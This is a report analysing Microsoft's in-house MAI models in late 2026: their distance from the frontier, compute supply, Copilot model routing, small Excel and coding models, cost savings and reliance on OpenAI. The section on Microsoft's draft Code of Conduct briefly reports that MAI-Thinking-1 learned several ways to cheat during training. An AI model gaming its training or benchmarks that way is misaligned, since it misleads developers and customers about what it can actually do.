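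Six months is a respectable gap for a team that was not allowed to train at this scale until October 2025, but it probably understates Microsoft's distance from the frontier, because Microsoft chose the tests and reasoning was already MAI-Thinking-1's strongest area. The statement included no comparable results for long software projects or other agentic work.

No finished general-purpose model built on MAI-Base-2 seems to have reached customers by early December. Microsoft announced seven new models on 18 November, but a few days later it described the larger one as still in training.

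### Where the frontier was in early December 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the best model available when OpenAI released it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that it scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost. It led the same firm's coding index with 80 points when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. (Artificial Analysis had evidently made its main index harder since early June, when the older Opus 4.8 had 61.4 points.)

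Sol was already out of date when Microsoft was about to overtake it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* marks the model as deprecated and recommends GPT-6 Sol instead. By then, OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz calls the improvement in pre-training from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, and OpenAI's chart shows another internal model further ahead. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first at its highest setting. Astra, Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 were the strongest public models in early December.

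If Microsoft released a model at the end of the year that was slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, it would still be one generation behind. Many customers might not mind, since Sol was an excellent model in the summer and remained just as good at writing reports and fixing code after OpenAI replaced it. But Suleyman was aiming for the state of the art, which Microsoft had not yet reached.

Nadella prefers another standard. "Outcome per dollar is the frontier," he wrote in November, citing MAI-Base-2's efficient pre-training, Rocket and Microsoft's newest models as examples. This is a sensible aim for a company that has to serve hundreds of millions of people, and Microsoft may reach it sooner than the different aim Suleyman gave Bloomberg in April. A company can offer the most useful work per dollar with a model that fails at the hardest problems. OpenAI's recent results in mathematics came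 from making models better at those problems.

### Microsoft's supply of computing power

In April, Suleyman said that Microsoft could not yet train models at the largest scale and that the capacity would arrive later in the year. At least some of that capacity did arrive. Microsoft used chips equivalent to about 40,000 H100s for MAI-Base-2, twice the size of the cluster that trained MAI-Base-1, but xAI had already used more than 100,000 H100s for Grok in 2025.

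A lack of money does not explain the difference. Ehsan reports that Microsoft spent $115.95 billion on capital projects in its 2026 financial year. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, the main training run of MAI-Base-2 would have cost about $58 million, or 0.05% of that. Earlier experiments and later reinforcement learning add a great deal to the cost, but even a total ten times as high would equal only about 0.5% of the capital spending.

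Customers still want the chips that Microsoft needs for training. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in more than $37 billion a year by the spring. Every large training run uses chips that Microsoft could have rented out immediately, for a model that may not earn money until a year later. But Ehsan notes that Microsoft keeps the margin when its own model answers a question in Copilot, and in July Amy Hood, the finance chief, called using a wider range of models "a margin improvement opportunity".

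Microsoft's own chips could ease the shortage. In the keynote at its Build conference in June, Microsoft AI called designing chips and models together "a key advantage", because every watt counts at its scale. Microsoft runs MAI-Thinking-1 on its Maia 200 chips but trained MAI-Base-2 on Nvidia hardware, so for now Maia helps with training mainly by handling other work, such as Copilot requests, which frees Nvidia chips for research.

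Maia chips might also be useful in reinforcement learning, where most of the chips only generate answers. Moving that work to Maia would free a lot of Nvidia hardware. But the move would take careful engineering, because two kinds of chip can round numbers differently, and Microsoft built Rocket partly to remove such differences.

More chips alone will not be enough to catch up. Matching MAI-Base-2 with MAI-Base-1's design would take at least 22 times as much computation as MAI-Base-1 used. Another improvement of the same size would probably require at least another 22-fold increase, since returns diminish as models improve. Without further gains in efficiency, Microsoft would need about 350,000 GB200 chips for 38 days. This estimate is rough because Microsoft measured efficiency on its own tests, not on OpenAI's code. Better design contributed more to MAI-Base-2's improvement than extra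 chips did. The next base model will depend on whether Microsoft's researchers can find comparable gains after already adopting some of the best-known improvements.

The contract with OpenAI is unlikely to hinder Microsoft's plan. Its remaining thresholds, where they apply, are well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of 2025, and MAI-Base-2 used a smaller cluster than xAI had for Grok that year.

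### The draft Code of Conduct

While MAI-Base-2 was still in pre-training, Microsoft was deciding how its future models should behave. On 14 September, with *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a draft Code of Conduct for MAI models. The draft code turns what Suleyman had called humanist superintelligence into rules.

The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if they can finish it only by working around the rules.

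That last rule could affect how Microsoft's models compare with others. MAI-Thinking-1 had learned several ways to cheat during its training. A model that gives up instead of cheating is better for customers, but it may score lower on benchmarks that leave such shortcuts open.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training when it was published, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code would probably have little influence on a model built on MAI-Base-2 and released before then, but one released later in 2027 could be among the first that Microsoft trained to follow it.

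## Replacing OpenAI's models in Copilot and Azure

Microsoft can use other models for some of Copilot's work, which would reduce its use of OpenAI's technology even before it has a frontier model of its own. It started with Anthropic's models in 2025 and added its own in 2026.

### Copilot's second supplier

In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft president who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed to Nadella that Microsoft pay Anthropic for its models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post retelling a report by The Information, quotes Lamanna as saying that this was "heresy" at the time. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost, and its commercial chief, Judson Althoff, objected to the price of Anthropic's. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in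 which Anthropic's models were better at math in Excel and made better-looking slides.

Microsoft brought Anthropic's models into Office that September. Holmes's *Microsoft Hopes Anthropic Will Solve Its Copilot Problems* describes Office Agent, a new tool that made complex presentations and spreadsheets from short written requests.

Lamanna also had a longer-term reason. He thought it would be dangerous to build Copilot on the assumption of "model monogamy", because Microsoft would come to depend on how one company's models behave. Instructions and error checks that suit one model may work badly with another, so switching becomes more expensive the longer a company waits. By July 2026 Nadella was telling investors that Microsoft kept Copilot's tools, memory and context separate from any one family of models. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* quotes his conclusion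 that "every model is substitutable".

Copilot's sales improved. In January, Microsoft reported 15 million users of the business version. In May, according to Fortune (2026), less than 4.5% of Microsoft's 450 million office customers paid for Copilot, or about 20 million people at most. By October, Copilot had more than 30 million corporate users. Anthropic's models may have helped, but Microsoft also reorganised the Copilot teams and made a more capable "agent mode" the default, so it is hard to attribute the growth to any one cause.

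By October, Microsoft was on track to pay its new supplier, Anthropic, more than $2 billion a year for Copilot. OpenAI's models had caught up in the meantime, and Lamanna had agent mode use them more because Microsoft pays no fee for them, only for the chips they run on. This partly reversed Copilot's first move away from OpenAI within about a year.

### How Copilot chooses a model

Copilot can now make this choice for each task. Lamanna's teams built a router, which uses one of Microsoft's own language models to find the cheapest model that can do the job without a loss of quality. With x for the request and m for a model, the rule amounts to this:

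choose the m with the lowest cost(m, x), as long as quality(m, x) is good enough

If someone asks Copilot to total a column of expenses, a small model can do it as well as a large one, so the router picks the small one for its lower price. If the same person asks for a five-year forecast built from three sets of accounts, the router may rate only a GPT and a Claude model as good enough, and then compare their costs.

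The difficult part is estimating how good each model's answer will be before any model has done the work. If the router overestimates a cheap model, the user gets a poor answer, and if it underestimates one, Microsoft pays for a more capable model than the task needed.

Most Office users leave Copilot in its automatic mode, so Microsoft can move work from one laboratory's models to another's without asking users to change anything. It has much less freedom on Azure, where customers pick the models for their own software. These customers seem to like having a choice. *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of the results for July to September 2026, reports that the number of customers building agents with several models had grown fivefold in a year.

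Programmers can also combine models through Copilot Fusion. Nadella told investors in October that Fusion had come second or third on a coding benchmark and could deliver frontier performance 45% faster and 75% more cheaply. A good combination can apparently come close to the best single model, but it presumably still needs a strong model for the hardest steps.

### Small MAI models in GitHub Copilot and Excel

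Microsoft first replaced other models with its own for images and speech. In its April 2026 earnings call, the company said MAI models were already generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and that it was working to use MAI-Transcribe-1 in Copilot and Teams.

On 7 July Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had also begun using MAI text models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's in some features. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) cites one person familiar with the strategy, who said Microsoft was using MAI to save money and that it now handled "tens of thousands of prompts" in programs such as Excel and Outlook. Copilot processes many millions of prompts a week, so if the MAI figure is also weekly, its share was probably about 1% or less. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) adds that Microsoft also chose MAI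 where data-location rules favoured it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic.

Two weeks later, Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) explained how the company had made the Excel model. Microsoft started with MAI-Code-1-Flash, the small coding model it had announced in June, and did the post-training inside GitHub Copilot's harness so the model could train with the same commands and error messages it would encounter in use.

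Microsoft compared MAI-Code-1-Flash in live use with two other small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Programmers accepted its code about 10% more often, and it typically used 10% fewer tokens. Compared with users of GPT-5.4 Mini, its users were also 6% more likely to come back on several days, and compared with users of Haiku, 11% more likely. Programmers have good reason to reject code that doesn't work, so these figures are in some ways better evidence than a benchmark. But Microsoft does not say whether it assigned people to the models at random, and those who try a new model may differ from those who don't.

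To turn the coding model into an Excel model, Microsoft gave it further reinforcement learning:

1. The model receives a request and a spreadsheet in a practice version of Excel.
2. It chooses an action, carries it out with Excel's tools, reviews the result and continues.
3. A grader scores the finished work.
4. Software adjusts the model's weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely.

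The coding practice was a sensible start, because work in a spreadsheet also consists of precise steps whose results a computer can often check.

In June, Suleyman claimed that a tuned MAI model matched GPT-5.4 in Excel. By late July, Microsoft claimed, based on user feedback, that its Excel model matched the newer GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks.

User feedback is a weak test of accuracy because people can easily see that a chart looks wrong but may not notice that a formula leaves out the last row. The most common tasks are also likely to be among the easier ones. The claim is good evidence that Microsoft's router can send routine Excel work to a small model without annoying customers, but it doesn't show that the model could replace GPT-5.6 for a complicated forecast.

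The Excel model can also ease Microsoft's shortage of computing power. It runs on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which are older than the GB200s that trained MAI-Base-2. Moving requests to the older chips leaves more room on the new ones for paying customers or research, which can include training larger models.

Microsoft planned to repeat the method for Copilot Chat, Outlook, PowerPoint and other products. By November it had used its coding model to make a single model for Microsoft 365, called MAI Work Flash, according to TrustList's directory entry for the coding model, *MAI Code 2 Flash*. The share of Copilot's traffic that MAI Work Flash handles is not public.

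### The models of November 2026

On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft announced seven more models. MAI Code 2 is for complex programming, such as changing many files at once, and MAI Code 2 Flash is for explanations and small fixes. GitHub made both available in Copilot that day and included the Flash version in the free plan (GitHub, 2026).

Microsoft AI compared MAI Code 2 with two much more expensive models. By its account, the model has 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's quality for about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's for 5%. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, gives the scores behind the comparison with Opus, in percent of tasks passed:

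| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1 | 57.5 |
| Average | 63.2 | 65.3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1. MAI Code 2's average is close to Opus's because its leads on two tests offset most of its 14-point deficit on SWE-Atlas. Aleinikov treats that deficit as a warning against using the model for complex work across a whole code repository. A company that mostly needs such work would get much worse results than it would expect from the "96%" figure, while one with simpler tasks might get better results.

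The Terminal-Bench score is the most encouraging for Microsoft. In June, a different model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored only 46.0 on an earlier version of the test, so the comparison is rough. Still, the difference suggests that Microsoft has learned a lot about post-training for agents, the area where it was weakest.

Microsoft ran the tests itself, using GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. It had trained its earlier coding model for Copilot and probably trained this one for it too, whereas Anthropic's models might do better in Claude Code. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2*, Microsoft acknowledged that it had not yet tuned the new models for fundamental science or very long agent tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol was no longer OpenAI's newest model, since GitHub added GPT-6.2 Sol to Copilot on the same day as MAI Code 2.

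In a blind test with 258 people, reviewers preferred MAI Code 2's website and app designs to those of GPT-6.1 Sol in 64% of cases. This too was Microsoft's own test. In the days after the launch, TrustList found no independent test of MAI Code 2, and Aleinikov noted that the model was missing from the Artificial Analysis index.

Microsoft makes similar claims for its smaller models. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives MAI Code 2 Flash an average of 61.0% on three of the four coding tests, compared with 55.1% for GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Microsoft also said that its new cybersecurity model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beat GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. That is a striking result against one of OpenAI's strongest models, but it applies only to the kind of work Microsoft built its model to do.

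### How much a switch can save

吴 reports an average cost per task of $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5. These figures make it easy to estimate what a customer would save.

Suppose a company gives GPT-6.1 Sol a million coding tasks a month, then moves 30% of them to MAI Code 2. Assume the company's tasks cost the same as those in Microsoft's tests, and MAI Code 2 does the moved tasks as well as GPT-6.1 Sol would.

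Before: 1,000,000 × $0.761 = $761,000

After: 700,000 × $0.761 + 300,000 × $0.309 = $625,400

The company saves $135,600, or 18%. In general, the saving is

s × (1 − r)

where s is the share of tasks that move and r is the new model's cost divided by the old one's.

This saving may not last, because Aleinikov points out that MAI Code 2's current price is a half-price offer that ends on 17 May 2027. At full price, a task would cost about $0.62, or 81% of the cost with Sol, and the company in the example would save less than 6%. It would lose even that saving if MAI Code 2 failed on about a fifth of the transferred tasks and they had to be repeated on Sol. MAI Code 2 would still cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, so a company using Opus 5.5 would cut its bill by 27% if it moved 30% of its tasks.

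The calculation is different when Microsoft makes the switch inside Copilot. With OpenAI's models it pays only for computing, so it saves only if the MAI model uses fewer or cheaper chips. With Anthropic's it also avoids a fee. If Microsoft moved 30% of its $2 billion of Anthropic work to models that cost it a tenth as much, it would save

$2 billion × 0.30 × 0.90 = $540 million a year

The example takes its one-tenth ratio from the full price of MAI Code 2 relative to Opus 5.5. The real saving could well be smaller, because Copilot presumably also uses Anthropic's cheaper models. But the example shows why Anthropic may lose more from MAI's early successes than OpenAI does.

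Microsoft has also been making OpenAI's models cheaper to run, which weakens the case for replacing them. In January, Microsoft told investors it had increased the throughput of the OpenAI models behind its Copilots by 50%. In April, it said it was using OpenAI's intellectual property to lower its costs.

### Tuning a model for one customer

On Azure, Microsoft has to persuade customers to choose MAI models. One of its main offers is Frontier Tuning, which adapts a model to a customer's work, much as Microsoft adapted its coding model to Excel.

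Microsoft (2026) described the service in June, when it was in private preview. The customer provides records of real workflows, the tools its employees use, ways to judge results and similar material. Microsoft sets up a private training environment, where the model can practise without affecting the customer's live systems. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to the customer's standards. Suleyman calls these environments "training gyms for AI" and says that the customer controls the resulting model.

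Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* lists some early results. AT&T says its version of MAI Code 2 Flash beats GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network and costs a fiftieth as much. Optimizely, which makes software for testing websites, raised a model's score on its own benchmark from 66.1 to 83.6, which also beat Sol. Alaska Airlines reports 91% accuracy in classifying aircraft reports.

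The most detailed claim comes from Woven by Toyota, which develops software for automated driving. It tuned MAI Code 2 Flash on its past corrections for MISRA, a coding standard for the car industry. The company then tested the tuned model on cases where fixes from frontier models had needed human rework, and found that its fixes were ready to use in 44% of them, at less than a tenth of the cost. This does not show that the tuned model is better overall, because the test covered only cases where the frontier models had done badly. The tuned model might have failed on some cases that they got right.

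The comparisons with Sol have a similar limitation if, as seems likely, Sol had no such training on the customer's data. They support the claim that a small model with the right training can beat a large general one at a narrow task, but don't show whose model is the better starting point.

Some customers can also obtain the weights of Microsoft's models through a programme called MAI Licensed Weights, initially as part of consulting projects. That could appeal to companies that worry about depending on a supplier. But Frontier Tuning does not remove OpenAI from Azure, because the system can try several models from both Microsoft AI and OpenAI before returning an answer.

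### OpenAI as supplier and as customer

Microsoft depends on OpenAI for the models in its products and for revenue, because OpenAI is one of its largest computing customers. An MAI model can reduce only the first dependence. Even with every Copilot request running on its own models, Microsoft would lose a great deal of revenue if OpenAI could not pay for the computing it had ordered.

Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported in August on an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI. A rough check supports the figure. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year by the spring, and Fortune reported that Azure's AI revenue had more than doubled in a year. If all of Microsoft's AI revenue doubled every year, it would have reached an annual rate of about $52 billion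 in the quarter to September. OpenAI contributed $10 billion in that quarter, or $40 billion at an annual rate, about three quarters of the total. The true share could be lower, because Microsoft may not count all of OpenAI's payments as AI revenue. But the payments are large enough to explain the estimate on their own, which suggests that it mainly reflects OpenAI's spending as a customer.

OpenAI is less important to Microsoft as a whole. Its $10 billion was about 11% of the company's revenue of $92.3 billion that quarter.

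Future revenue looks more concentrated. Microsoft's remaining performance obligation is the value of work that business customers have contracted for but not yet received. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that it rose from $392 billion at the end of September 2025 to $625 billion three months later, after OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. LexisNexis' *Microsoft reorders Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* put OpenAI's share at roughly 45% in March 2026, which works out to about $281 billion.

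When asked about this in January, Microsoft's management said the contracts were signed and the partnership was solid. It also said the other 55% came from many industries and regions and had grown by 28%, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call. This is reassuring about Microsoft's other customers but doesn't make OpenAI more likely to pay.

The total was $678 billion at the end of June 2026 and $677 billion at the end of September. These figures do not separate OpenAI from other customers, but OpenAI's share has probably fallen. If its contracts were still worth $281 billion, they would make up 42% of the September total. If it had used $10 billion of them in each of the three quarters since December, the share would be 37%. Microsoft signed another large Azure contract in the September quarter, and if the customer was OpenAI, the share could be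 higher.

Demand for Azure still exceeded supply in October, so if OpenAI bought less, other customers could rent many of the chips, though perhaps not all at once or at the same price. Replacing OpenAI's models in Copilot could even make Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI as a customer, because a smaller model would free chips and OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to rent them.

### Whether Microsoft needs a frontier model

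Microsoft can therefore justify a frontier model only by how it would help the company's products and its position as a buyer. People at Microsoft emphasise different goals, and outsiders have offered their own explanations.

Suleyman wants Microsoft to own a model that ranks with the best. Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, shares the long-term aim of self-sufficiency, though he talks more about cost and reliability. One argument for self-sufficiency is that Copilot's suppliers are also its competitors. Anthropic sells Claude Cowork, an office agent that Copilot Cowork closely resembles, and could keep its best features for its own product or charge Microsoft more. Routing requests to other models would not help if competitors owned all the good ones and did the same.

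A strong in-house model would also help Microsoft make better small ones through distillation. Suleyman has banned distillation from other laboratories' models, so only Microsoft's own can serve as teachers. Microsoft has already used distillation to transfer abilities from one MAI model to the next, and it could do the same with a model built on MAI-Base-2. Without a strong teacher, the small models in Excel and GitHub Copilot might improve more slowly than competitors' models.

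This argument supports building a very strong model more than it supports matching the best one. In October, Microsoft told investors that MAI models were meant to approach the abilities of leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. That is an easier goal than the state of the art Suleyman promised for 2027, and close to what MAI-Base-2 seems to have achieved. Microsoft could still use a model a few months behind the leaders to train smaller ones, and having it would still let the company refuse a bad offer from a supplier. Suleyman has not proposed dropping other companies' models. IntuitionLabs cites his remark that Microsoft still has OpenAI, Anthropic and thousands of other models in Foundry.

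Lamanna's approach is to offer the best of everyone's models, and Copilot's recent history supports it. Anthropic had the better models for office work in 2025, and OpenAI caught up in 2026. Microsoft benefited both times without having to train the models itself. If it had relied on its own model, it would have had to pay to keep up with both labs. It could also add cheaper suppliers, and was looking into hosting DeepSeek and other open models in Copilot Cowork, according to The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*.

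The approach works best while several laboratories compete and are willing to sell. It can be expensive when one of them is ahead, as with the $2 billion a year for Anthropic. Lamanna wants Microsoft to be "the Costco of AI", where everyone can buy at low prices, and that requires suppliers who cannot dictate their terms. MAI models now play roughly the same role in Copilot as Costco's own brand does in its stores.

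Others think the effort is mainly about cost. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for "Good Enough" Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft as betting that software teams need affordable models for particular tasks more than frontier performance on every job. If most office work is routine, and a small model can do it as well as GPT-5.6, Microsoft can save money on most requests and buy a better model for the rest. It would then have little reason to spend heavily on gaining the last few points on a benchmark.

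This explains what Microsoft has done so far better than Suleyman's goal does. The known cases in which MAI models replaced others in Copilot involve small or specialised models, and Bloomberg's source gave cost as the reason. But hard tasks may make up a much larger share of Copilot's value to customers than of its workload. A company might pay $6 for a fix to a large program if the fix would take an engineer a day. On SWE-Atlas, Opus 5.5 passed a third more tasks than MAI Code 2. If customers come to judge Copilot by such work, Microsoft will need a frontier model, and it will have to keep buying from OpenAI and Anthropic until it has one.
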